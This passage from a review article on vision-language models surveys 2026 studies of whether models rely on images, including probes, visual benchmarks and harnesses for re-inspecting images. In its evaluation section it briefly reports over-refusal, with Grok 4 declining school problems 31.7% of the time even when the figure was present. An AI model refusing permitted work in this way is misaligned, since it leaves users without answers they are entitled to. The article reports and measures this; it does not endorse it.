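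Training can make models more likely to decline a question when the image is blank or wrong. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten open models answered 45% to 88% of such questions before training and 3% to 18% after. The trained models never answered from blank images, and their remaining errors involved wrong images of the expected type, such as another patient's scan. However, training also made them sometimes decline when the image was fine.

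A separate program can also check the image first. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to measure how well the patches of an image match the question, and withheld the answer when the match was poor. The rate of unsupported answers, which had been 57% to 75% depending on the model, fell to 7.5%.

### When the image contradicts expectations

A stricter test uses an image that contradicts what the model would say without it. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They first had each model complete a sentence about the scene without the picture, and kept only the cases where it gave the expected answer. If the model then answers "eagle" when shown the picture, the picture must have changed its answer.

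Three frontier models were tested in November 2026. The table shows the percentage of the time each model gave the answer shown in the picture. The crops cover only 41 to 58 pictures per model.

| Model | Usable conflicts | Clear picture | Strong blur | Strong noise | Cropped to the object | Cropped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 318 | 90.1 | 76.1 | 79.3 | 83 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 297 | 92.0 | 84.2 | 87.9 | 91 | 30 |
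| Gemini 4 Argon | 314 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 90 | 51 |

These scores leave out the 10% to 12% of replies that matched neither the expected answer nor the one in the picture. Counting them as failures would lower the results for clear pictures by 9 to 11 points. Even then, all three models followed the picture in most cases. This is much better evidence that they use images than any ordinary benchmark score.

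Eleven open models followed the picture 64% to 82% of the time. For each of them, Vankadaru and DuTell fitted the formula

log(P / (1 − P)) = a log τ − b π + c

where P is the probability that the model follows the picture, τ is the picture's clarity and π is how strongly the model favors the expected answer without it. The weights a and b were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models, so both clarity and expectation matter. But together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation, so the formula can't predict what a model will do with a particular picture.

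Tests can also understate the effect of blur, because some of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels a side, which removes most of the blur from a large original. Vankadaru and DuTell found a clear effect when they blurred the pictures after shrinking them.

The object that breaks the expectation affected the answers most. Blurring it alone cut the odds of the pictured answer over the expected one by 45% to 85%, depending on the model. Graying out an area of the same size elsewhere changed those odds by at most 14%. When the whole picture was blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of answers that followed the picture by 10 to 35 percentage points. Sharpening an object that was already clear didn't help.

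The conflicts in these pictures are deliberately odd, but models also make mistakes on ordinary photos. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three older LLaVA models on pairs of photos for which the same yes-or-no question has opposite answers. Accuracy was 22 to 37 percentage points lower on the photo that contradicted the answer the model gave without an image than on the photo that agreed with it.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

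Vankadaru and DuTell also traced how the picture affects the answer inside the open models. They ran a model on a color picture and replaced some of its internal vectors with those from a gray copy. In the early layers, this changed the result only at the image tokens, while in the late layers it mattered mainly at the position where the model outputs its answer. The effect shifted from the image tokens to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network.

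They then looked for the attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer, that pass this evidence into the answer. Disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture, in seven of eight architectures. Amplifying the heads corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the expectation instead. In those cases, the model had evidence from the picture, but that evidence had too little effect on the answer.

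In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model answers without relying on an image it was given. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input, on the open models Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL 32B. They labelled a response a mirage if, without the image, the model gave the same answer in similar words, and grounded if it said it couldn't answer. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they paired rewordings of the same question that led to different labels.

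On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, simple probes were 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 62% and 59% for a classifier that used only the words of the response. Guessing would be 50% accurate. On two other benchmarks, the probes were 57% to 68% accurate, in one case only about a percentage point better than the words-only classifier.

Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the model's vectors with and without the image, was 96% to 97% accurate on VQA-RAD. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the labels also came from comparing those two conditions. A more basic problem with the labels is that a model can give the same answer both times without having ignored the image, since an easily guessed answer may also be plainly visible.

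Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. The model may answer from the wording alone, or it may form something like a false image internally and answer from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks. For Ovis, the wording of an MMMU-Pro question typically made the right answer about three times as likely, while on VQA-RAD it made the right answer less likely. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't change the internal vectors to see whether the answers would change accordingly.

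### Seeing an object without knowing the fact

Some wrong answers about images aren't failures of vision. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models questions such as which country a landmark is in, excluding every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image.

For each remaining question, the researchers tested whether the model recognized the subject, which required answering yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. If it did but had answered the original question wrong, they asked again with the name in the question. A right answer then meant that the model had learned the fact but hadn't retrieved it when the subject was shown but not named. Another wrong answer meant that it probably hadn't learned the fact.

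Questions with missing facts were usually the largest group, at 37% to 64% of the total, depending on the model and dataset. The models failed to recognize the subject in 6% to 26% of cases, so a better encoder wouldn't fix most of these errors.

Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model wrote its answer. The scores below, out of 100, reflect both how many of a probe's detections are correct and how many of the cases it finds. The score for a random probe depends on how common each outcome is, so only the gap within each row is meaningful.

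| What the probe predicts | Best probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognizes the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether an unrecognized subject is due to a degraded image | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer will be right after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether the model lacks the fact or can't recall it | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 comes from images that the researchers blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded, so the probe may mostly detect that damage. Performance on the distinction in the last row is barely better than chance, even though an agent needs that distinction to decide whether to look up the fact or just name the object first.

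Using the probes to choose a remedy raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. But GPT-5 carried out the remedies, and the missing facts it supplied made the largest contribution in most settings. Much of the gain therefore came from GPT-5's help rather than the accuracy of the probes.

### What a sound evaluation should include

An evaluation should start with the ordinary prompt and no image, without telling the model that anything is missing. This gives a baseline score to compare with the score when images are included. A second run, also without the image, should explicitly allow the model to decline to answer, which tests whether it can recognize that it lacks evidence. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also hides the question, and in one version shows only the answer options, which can reveal whether the correct answer can be guessed from the options alone. If a benchmark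 has a training set, training a text-only model on it is an even harder test.

The next step is to change the image. A model can easily notice a blank image, so the evaluation also needs an incorrect image of the same kind as the original. Pairs of images with opposite answers to the same question are even better, because a model that ignores the image answers exactly half of the questions correctly. Blurring the relevant object, and then an equal area elsewhere, tests whether the answer depends on the right part of the picture. The blur must be strong enough to remain after the model resizes the image.

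Questions about several images need one more control, because a single image may be enough. *ASTERISM* (2026) measures this with

ρ = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with text only) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with text only)

If a model scores 40% from the text alone, 55% with one image and 60% with all of them, ρ is 0.75, meaning one image provides three-quarters of the benefit. Many of the questions used to test the 23 models could be answered from just one image. But an agent that has to compare screenshots from before and after a click needs both.

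Averages can hide changes in both directions, so researchers should compare answers question by question and repeat each condition to measure chance variation. They should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) also separates refusals that cite missing evidence from other refusals. Refusing too often is a failure too. Grok 4 declined to answer the school problems 31.7% of the time even when it had the figure.

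Finally, evaluators should read a sample of the correct answers. Croteau and Heffernan did this for 68 problems that at least one reasoning model had solved and the other models in the study had not. In 15 of the 68, the model had misread the figure but still reached the right answer.

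## What do the best models see well, and what do they miss?

Even a model that uses its images sees some things much better than others. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest recent comparisons. In September, the team tested six multimodal models on 55 benchmarks covering 34 capabilities, from reading text to locating organs in CT scans. Where possible, they compared the results with scores for people and for a reference model, usually one trained only for that task.

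OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the six on 32 of the 34 capabilities. These are some of its results:

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 94.1 | – |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Detecting objects in 2D | 89.1 | – | 78.4 |
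| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | – | 91.0 |
| 3D reconstruction error (lower is better) | 1.40 | – | 0.61 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

The other five models' scores varied much more from task to task. Claude Fable 5 scored 97.5 for reading text and 87.0 for locating something from a description, but only 31.1 for detecting objects. It could apparently find one thing when told what to look for, but not list everything in a crowded scene. All six models scored between 93.8 and 98.1 for reading text, so a developer can't use that score to predict how a model will do on the other tasks.

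### Meaning and measurement

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that the models do best on tasks that depend on what a picture means and worst on tasks that require exact output. They found the largest gaps in measuring distances, restoring photographs, following outlines from frame to frame, and making fine distinctions that require expert knowledge.

In one restoration test, the input was a dark photo of a bowling alley. GPT-6 Astra, directing an image generator, returned a bright and believable picture, but four pins had become five, an empty lane had gained pins, and the lettering on a banner had changed. The score for this task is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

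PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / E)

M is the highest value a pixel can have, and E is the average squared error. GPT-6 Astra averaged 17.7 decibels and the specialist 30.7. A gap of 13 decibels means roughly 20 times the squared error. Some of that error may be harmless, since making a picture slightly too bright all over also lowers the score, but extra pins matter if an agent has to count them.

In pathology images, the models could often locate a cell nucleus but had trouble identifying its type. The score is an average over the types, so rare types count as much as common ones. A model that scored 80 on two common types and 5 on eight rare ones would score 20 overall.

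Some results don't fit the pattern. Visual recognition is mostly about meaning, yet GPT-6 Astra scored 21.9 points below people on it, one of the largest gaps in the study. Part of this gap may come from missing knowledge rather than poor vision, because the 55 benchmarks include WorldVQA, which tests knowledge of particular things in the world. Object detection is a kind of measurement, but GPT-6 Astra beat the specialist by 10.7 points.

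The scoring rule explains much of the success at detection. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5:

IoU = area the two boxes share / total area they cover

A predicted box of the right size can be off to one side by a third of its width and still meet a threshold of 0.5, because its overlap with the correct box is half the total area the two cover. The threshold for finding a described object in a 3D scene is only 0.25, which allows a shift of 60% of the box's width. Depth estimation and 3D reconstruction have no such threshold, so every error lowers the score.

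GPT-6 Astra also beat the specialist at segmentation (outlining objects in a still image), by 81.3 to 77.0. That test has no threshold either, but it probably uses ReasonSeg, a benchmark that describes its targets indirectly, so a large part of the task is working out what to outline. The results therefore better support a narrower version of the pattern, in which the models do well when a roughly correct location is enough or when the hard part is finding the right object.

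The references also vary in strength. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 for locating structures in 3D medical scans, above the 3D specialist's 59.4, but 61.5 on flat medical images, below the 2D specialist's 81.8. It more likely leads in 3D because that specialist is weak, dating from 2024 and using a small Llama 2 model, than because the third dimension makes the task easier. Some references aren't specialists. For finding described objects in 3D scenes, the reference is Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older general model that scored 46.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8, and people scored 95.0.

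### What more reasoning and specialist tools changed

Rasheed and colleagues also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could close the gaps by reasoning for longer or using tools. More reasoning brought it up to the reference level in 2D spatial reasoning and in 3D object detection, where a model may recognize a chair immediately but still have to work out its position, size and orientation. Segmentation also improved, but leveled off at the higher reasoning settings. The gains were smaller in some tasks the model already did well, and the highest settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest.

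Tools were a cheaper way to improve performance on some tasks, adding 4% to 20% to the cost. They helped with charts, documents, counting and flat medical images. To count objects, for example, the model marked each one and then counted the marks.

Specialist models can also supply what the general model lacks. A depth model can provide distances for a spatial question, and a dedicated detector can find small targets in satellite images. On that detection task, GPT-6 Astra scored 26.4 and the specialist 75.5. Unlike in the earlier delegated design, the language model also has the picture, so it can check the tool's answer. It still has to judge when its own reading of the image isn't good enough, a problem Rasheed and colleagues leave open.

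### Puzzles for young children

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of visual tasks that need almost no language or schooling. Typical tasks include following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks and finding the one figure that differs from the rest. They took the task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. After choosing about 100 example pictures, they searched the web for similar ones and wrote 388 questions of 22 types. They dropped any question on which two independent experts couldn't agree.

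In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On a shorter version with 20 questions, most of the models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. The comparison with children is rough because they all came from one school and each question was worth five points.

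These scores are for models from 2025 and may not reflect how current models perform. Rasheed and colleagues tested newer models on BabyVision, but they combined it with other benchmarks and gave no separate score.

Chen and colleagues describe four types of failure:

- Losing fine detail. Gemini 3 Pro had to choose the piece that fitted a gap. It described the bumps and necks of each piece in words and picked the wrong one.
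- Losing track of a line. Three tangled lines led from pieces of trash to colored bins. The model switched lines at a crossing and swapped two of the bins.
- Failing to imagine a solid shape. Gemini 3 Pro got 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, while the adults got 100%.
- Mistaking appearance for the rule. In a series of octagons, the model followed the position of one color and missed how the whole pattern changed.

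A model's score could vary widely even between similar tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on one type of line-following puzzle and 13.2% on another. Each type had few questions, but the difference is large enough that the model's ability to follow a line probably depends on the type of puzzle.

Chen and colleagues attribute all four failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language can't express. Image vectors enter the language model without first becoming words, so this isn't literally true of the input, but it may be true of the reasoning, which the models write out as text.

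The evidence for this theory is mixed. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles, its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on visual tracking, which is especially hard to put into words, fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. That fits the theory, although the drop is about the size of the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues also tested image generators that could draw a solution instead of describing it. If words were the main obstacle, drawing should have helped, but the generators solved none of the mazes. This isn't decisive either, because image generators may be worse at interpreting the puzzles. Alternatively, the encoder may lose a thin line or a small difference in shape before any reasoning starts.

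### Questions people can answer at a glance

Everything needed to solve a BabyVision puzzle is visible in the picture to a person who looks closely enough. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has questions that also require inferring something that isn't shown, such as whether a car would fit between two parked cars or why a person in a video stops running after a bus.

The benchmark has 522 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos. Models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, marks an answer correct only if it meets every point on a checklist. Two other grading models agreed with it on more than 95% of answers.

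People scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the paper, scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, so the questions do depend on them. Gemini 4 Argon was first on Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard with 55.4%, but its score and GPT-6 Astra's each have a margin of error of about four points. Nearly all the models did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles.

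Guo and colleagues classified 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faces, 41% to failing to infer something unseen, and only 5% to faulty reasoning. The boundary between the first two is debatable. Guo and colleagues count missing a decisive visual cue, which caused 21% of failures, as a failure of inference, but counting it as misreading would raise that group to 74%. Faulty reasoning also caused few of the failures on the abstract puzzles that Wang, Huang and colleagues studied.

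The models did better inside agent harnesses that let them inspect the images repeatedly. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3%, the highest score. Across the four combinations of model and harness, missed cues fell from 154 to 110, but the models mistook objects that overlap in the picture for objects lined up in space almost as often as before (101 times, down from 102).

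People got 94.9% of the physical and spatial questions right from the same flat images the models saw, so the images must contain enough clues about depth, such as shadows and the usual sizes of things. Zooming in can't recover the depth that a flat image has lost, as Guo and colleagues explain, but the models also fail to use the clues that remain.

In Guo and colleagues' results, OpenAI's Sol models rose from 30.0% with GPT-5.6 to 31.2% with GPT-6 and 46.6% with GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 30.5% with version 5 to 44.6% with version 5.5. These gains give some reason to doubt the researchers' claim that current ways of scaling models have brought limited progress on this ability. The gap with people is large but may not last long, since GPT-5.6 came out only in July 2026.

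### Furniture with a mistake in it

Scores on a more practical test have risen even faster. The research group Epoch AI shows a model a photo of IKEA furniture deliberately assembled wrong, and the model has to find the mistake using the instructions. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model in November 2025 was right 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra was right about 80% of the time in September 2026.

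The IKEA assembly test has only 60 photos, according to DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, so the 95% confidence interval around GPT-6 Astra's 80% accuracy runs from about 68% to 88%. The improvement is still far too large to be due to chance. The model typically took about three minutes per photo, which is fast enough for checking a finished shelf but too slow for an assistant that watches through a phone camera and warns people as they work.

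*rip classic benchmarks* describes another, informal furniture test by Epoch AI. Staff laid out and labeled the parts of a single IKEA kit, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40%, which isn't comparable with the 28% and the 80% because the task is different.

### Why the same model can match people and also trail far behind

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on 2D spatial reasoning in the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, but at its highest reasoning setting it scored 22% on the questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense about what is physically within reach. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on the same questions. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 27 of these questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but GPT-6 Astra's 74-point gap between the two kinds of spatial question still needs an explanation.

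Much of the gap between model and human scores comes from how researchers choose the tasks. Guo and colleagues drafted 3,466 questions and kept 522, rejecting any that required specialist knowledge or whose answers reviewers disagreed on. That rule is part of the reason people scored above 90%. Benchmarks based on exams have the opposite bias. On the medical questions that Rasheed and colleagues used, the human score was 45.5, and all six models beat it by at least 28 points. The gap therefore depends on which questions researchers kept and who answered them, so no single result measures the overall difference between human and machine vision. For a household robot, though, tasks that people find obvious are probably a fairer sample than medical exams.

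The answer format also affects scores. A model that can work out half the answers and guesses the rest will score 62.5% on average when each question has four options, but close to 50% when it has to write the answers itself. Without images, GPT-6 Astra got only 2.4% of the image questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense right, far less than the models in Asadi and colleagues' tests got on the multiple-choice MMMU-Pro. Part of the difference arises because Guo and colleagues wrote the Humanity's Sixth Sense questions to depend on the picture.

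Finally, benchmarks differ in how much error they allow. A text answer such as "the cup is near the edge of the table" can be correct even if the model's estimate of the distance is off by several centimeters. A depth map with the same error scores lower, and a gripper may miss the cup. Under the usual rule for object detection, a box around a cup 8 centimeters wide can be 2.7 centimeters off and still count as correct. A score based on that rule is good enough for an agent that only has to report a cup on the table, but not for one that has to pick the cup up by its handle.

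## Does it help to look at an image again while reasoning?

In tests by Guo and colleagues, models answered more questions correctly when their harness let them inspect a picture repeatedly. A person counting the windows of a building likewise looks from one window to the next and goes back if they lose count. Many multimodal models, however, convert a picture into vectors only once, before they reason about it.

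A model can still shift its attention among the image vectors as it reasons, as Zhang, Tao and colleagues point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026). But this helps only if the vectors hold the relevant detail in a form the model can use. The encoder usually produces them before anything has established which detail is relevant. For agents, earlier images may also no longer be available in full, because a long task can produce hundreds of screenshots and many harnesses delete or summarize the older ones to save space.

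The remedy is to store the original pictures outside the model and give the model tools for viewing them again.

### Cropping, enlarging and going back

In the earlier example, DeepSeek's service shrinks a cup from 100 pixels wide to 26, but the harness still has the original photo. If the model requests the area around the cup, the harness can crop a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel square from the photo and send it as a new image. The service doesn't need to shrink an image that small, so the cup stays 100 pixels wide and the model receives detail it didn't get the first time.

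*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets a model look at images again while reasoning. The harness saves every frame the agent's environment returns, including the intermediate frames of animations. The model can request any saved frame, or any rectangle within one, and the harness returns an enlarged view. The model can also request the color values in a rectangle as numbers, which helps when two shades look alike.

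In one game, when the board reset after a failed attempt, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns in a single call and used them to reconstruct the map. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple marker. The harness contains no trained model and only carries out these requests, so the agent still has to choose where to look.

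### Why enlarging can help without adding detail

Enlarging a picture by interpolation adds no information, but it can still change what the model answers.

*ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a shoe with four white stripes. At normal size, the stripes spanned 63 pixels, or about two tokens, and the model Qwen3.8 counted three. When the researchers enlarged the whole photo fourfold, the stripes spanned eight tokens and the model counted four.

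Linear decoders were trained to rebuild each 32-by-32-pixel region from its token, to test how fine a pattern the encoder preserves. They recovered at least half of the variation only for patterns with up to 0.77 cycles per token, or one cycle (a light band and a dark band) every 42 pixels. The shoe's pattern has about two cycles per token at normal size and 0.51 after enlargement.

However, 0.77 isn't a hard limit on what a token can hold. In another experiment, the researchers put 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple classifier counted the shapes correctly every time from the encoder's output, even with two shapes per token. The language model was right 93% to 100% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and never when there were more. In those cases, the encoder had preserved the count but the language model couldn't use it, much as in Abdullaeva and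 colleagues' geometry experiments. Enlarging the picture makes the language model's task easier by spreading the shapes over more tokens.

Cropping removes context that enlarging the whole picture would keep. In one example, a crop of a volleyball player's arms and the ball suggested one kind of hit, while the player's full pose showed another. The model also has to work out where the crop belongs in the full picture, because the position numbers of the crop's tokens start again from the top left corner. In one experiment, cropping pictures to an eighth of their width and height changed the encoder's vectors for a patch so much that they could be matched to the same patch in the full picture only 28% of the time.

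### Tasks that can't be solved at a glance

Zhang, Tao and colleagues built ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks that should require looking at a picture repeatedly. Each task has five pictures, for 85 in all. Some tasks involve scanning a whole picture, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. Others involve following a path, such as a tangled rope, or comparing shapes in different places.

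A program first drew each picture with random positions, outlines and curves, so that no short description would contain the answer. An image generator then turned the drawing into something like a photograph. Three people solved 96.1% of the items on average, so the generated pictures were evidently accurate enough to solve.

In July 2026, the best model without tools, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. It got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. GPT-5.5 solved 2.4% without the pictures, and also 2.4% when it had the pictures but did no reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored eight points higher than at its lowest and cost almost a hundred times as much.

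Answers had to be exactly right, so counting 11 objects instead of 12 scored zero, but most errors were bigger than that. Models missed a larger share of the objects when there were more of them. When asked to list what a path passes through, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never got a whole path right. On two tasks about finding differences between panels, GPT-5.5 at its higher reasoning settings answered "none" almost every time and missed every real difference.

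Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack active observation, but the scores don't fully establish this. A model that keeps returning to its image vectors will still lose track of a rope if the vectors don't distinguish that rope from the one it crosses. More reasoning would help little whether the model lacks active observation or its vectors lack the necessary detail. The ResVision experiments suggest that the initial encoding is at least part of the problem.

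### Agents that couldn't see their own code's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also tested three coding agents, which could write and run vision programs and view the resulting pictures. Claude Code with Fable 5 solved 50.6%, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 24.7%.

Code helped most with comparing shapes, which a program can do by cutting out a template and measuring how well it fits elsewhere. Following paths remained hard, with Codex solving 1 of 25 such items and the two Claude agents solving 3 and 10. None of the three solved any item that required counting tangled loops.

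The programs often failed on realistic textures. In one picture, strands joined beads laid out on cobblestones, and the agent had to count the enclosed regions. If a connected network has V points and E lines that don't cross, the number of enclosed regions is

F = E − V + 1

The picture had 68 beads and 77 strands, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. Codex used a color filter to find them, but cracks between the stones caused errors. Codex detected 56 beads and 67 strands and answered 12. It used the right formula and produced a picture of what it had detected, but it didn't notice the missing beads.

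In a similar case, Claude Code's program for solving a hedge maze treated a shadowed hedge as a corridor and found a route through it. The agent then viewed the route drawn over the maze and wrongly wrote that it never crossed a hedge. The agent had needed the program because it couldn't perceive the maze well enough on its own, and checking the route required the same kind of perception.

The agents viewed roughly 20 images per item, so they had many chances to look again. They took 12 to 15 minutes and cost $2.74 to $7.63 per item, while people took about half a minute. These models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, as newer models did on Guo and colleagues' benchmark.

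### A harness that remembers what it saw

Repeated inspection worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each frame is a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The score for a completed level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with the number h that a typical first-time human player needed:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If people need 20 actions and the agent uses 40, it gets 25%. An unfinished level gets zero, and later levels count for more.

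Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, adding one change to its harness at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Harness | Score | What the change did |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness with text grids | 13.33 | – |
| Images instead of text grids | 47.32 | cut the tokens per frame from about 4,000 to 308 |
| Higher limits | 51.66 | allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, so fewer runs stopped early |
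| One continuous conversation | 65.82 | kept a compressed version of old turns instead of deleting them |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 | let the agent record the rules it had worked out and its current plan |
| Saved frames and inspection | 94.10 | let the agent view any earlier frame or enlarge part of one |
| Color values | 99.00 | let the agent read exact colors as numbers |

The 34-point jump from text to images is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 13.33 is a published result from OpenAI's developer interface, while Han and colleagues ran all the other versions through Codex. Other settings can greatly affect scores here. For example, they cite an OpenAI post titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*.

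Images may have helped more by saving context space than by improving perception. One action can return up to seven frames, which take about 28,000 tokens as text and 2,200 as images. The official harness keeps 175,000 tokens and discards the oldest turns. If every action returned seven frames, an agent reading text would retain about six actions, while one viewing images would retain about 80. Han and colleagues also suspect this explains some of the gain.

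The later steps are directly comparable, and saving frames for the agent to inspect made the biggest difference, at 24 points. Some of that may again come from saving space, because the harness automatically sent only the last frame instead of every intermediate one. The agent could retrieve the others when it needed them.

With the complete harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 on 24 of the 25 games and 75 on the other. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on all 25, compared with an average of 40.68 in the official harness. It used 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human reference. Both models were released after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data. Results on the benchmark's private games would be stronger evidence.

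### When text is good enough

Han and colleagues then kept the full harness and only replaced the images with text grids. GPT-5.6 Sol played about as well with text and needed only slightly more actions. The main difference was token use, which was 71.9 million tokens per game with text and 30.7 million with images. Even images a quarter of the normal size, at 77 tokens each, gave similar scores.

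Other systems have done just as well by writing programs. They usually read the grid as numbers, write code that simulates the game, and check the simulation against what happens in the real game. One of them, Tycho, scored 100 with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

So reading text is not much of an obstacle in a small world made of discrete cells, since the grid contains everything in the frame. The serialization friction that Lo and colleagues found in small models evidently doesn't stop a frontier model with a good harness from playing these games, though it may partly explain the extra actions.

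GPT-6 Astra can even work out an image's layout without being told the row length. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it a text file of 45,000 numbers, the color values of a picture 100 pixels wide and 150 high, and told it not to use any tools except to read the file. It correctly guessed that the picture was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It was right again when they narrowed the picture to 94 pixels, a less obvious row length. They tested only one card, from Wikipedia, and the model may have seen that image in training, but working out the layout from the numbers is still remarkable.

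The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide an exact grid. When Han and colleagues rendered the same games in 3D, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell to 84.12 and it used more than twice as many actions. A robot with a camera has no grid to read, so a program has to produce one from the pixels. The coding agents in ActiveVision had to do this with beads and mazes, and it was often the step that failed.

### One larger view or several close ones

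The researchers behind *ResVision* used their findings to change both the first view and the later ones. Before the model sees a picture, their software enlarges it by a factor that depends on how fine its detail is:

s = p · f / f_c

Here p is the width of a token, 32 pixels, and f_c is the measured limit of 0.77 cycles per token. f is the frequency, in cycles per pixel, below which 90% of the variation in the most detailed parts of the picture lies. If f is 0.05, for example, the software enlarges the picture 2.1 times. The enlarged picture can use at most 4,096 tokens. When the model later requests a crop, it receives the enlarged crop and the full picture with a box marking the crop's location.

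The researchers compared this with a single view at normal size and with VISTA's tools, which return crops on their own. They used BabyVision, the benchmark of simple visual puzzles, and averaged the results over Kimi K3 and three smaller models. These are the scores in percent:

| Type of puzzle | Questions | Single view | VISTA | ResVision | Gain over VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 163 | 42.3 | 53.4 | 78.1 | 24.7 |
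| Recognizing patterns | 51 | 64.1 | 72.1 | 90.4 | 18.3 |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 39.7 | 49.9 | 68.1 | 18.2 |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 50.7 | 8.8 |

Kimi K3 did best, with 80.8% overall, compared with 49.7% for the best model in January 2026 and 94.1% for adults.

Much of the gain came from enlarging the first view. Qwen3.8 scored 47.2% with a single view at normal size, 56.6% with VISTA, and 70.9% with an enlarged view and no chance to look again. The full method raised this to 77.8%. A developer whose agent misses small details should therefore try larger images before building a system for repeated inspection. Choosing the size this way adds a moderate amount of input. Across 29 benchmarks, it raised Qwen3.8's average from 1,389 to 3,352 tokens.

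Line following improved least, probably because a crop shows only part of the line. Han and colleagues got a larger gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on 39 maze and line puzzles from BabyVision rose from 41.0% to 63.2% when it could use VISTA's tools. People score 92.3% on those puzzles. The two studies used different models and puzzle sets, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A weaker model may also be worse at choosing where to look.

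Across all 29 benchmarks, VISTA's tools changed the four models' average scores by between −0.5 and +3.2 points compared with a single view. The tools sometimes lowered scores sharply. For example, on MindCube, which requires combining several views of a space, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 80.8% to 60.9%. It scored 80.5% with ResVision, which suggests that VISTA's isolated crops had obscured how the views fit together. ResVision's overall scores were 1.5 to 4.8 points higher than VISTA's, but the comparison may favor ResVision because its developers ran both methods and VISTA was designed mainly for long games.

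More reasoning also helped here, unlike in ActiveVision. With ResVision's tools, Kimi K3's BabyVision score rose from 58.1% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.8% at its highest. The benchmarks differ too much to compare directly, but extra reasoning plausibly helps more when the model can use it to collect new views.

### Scientific images

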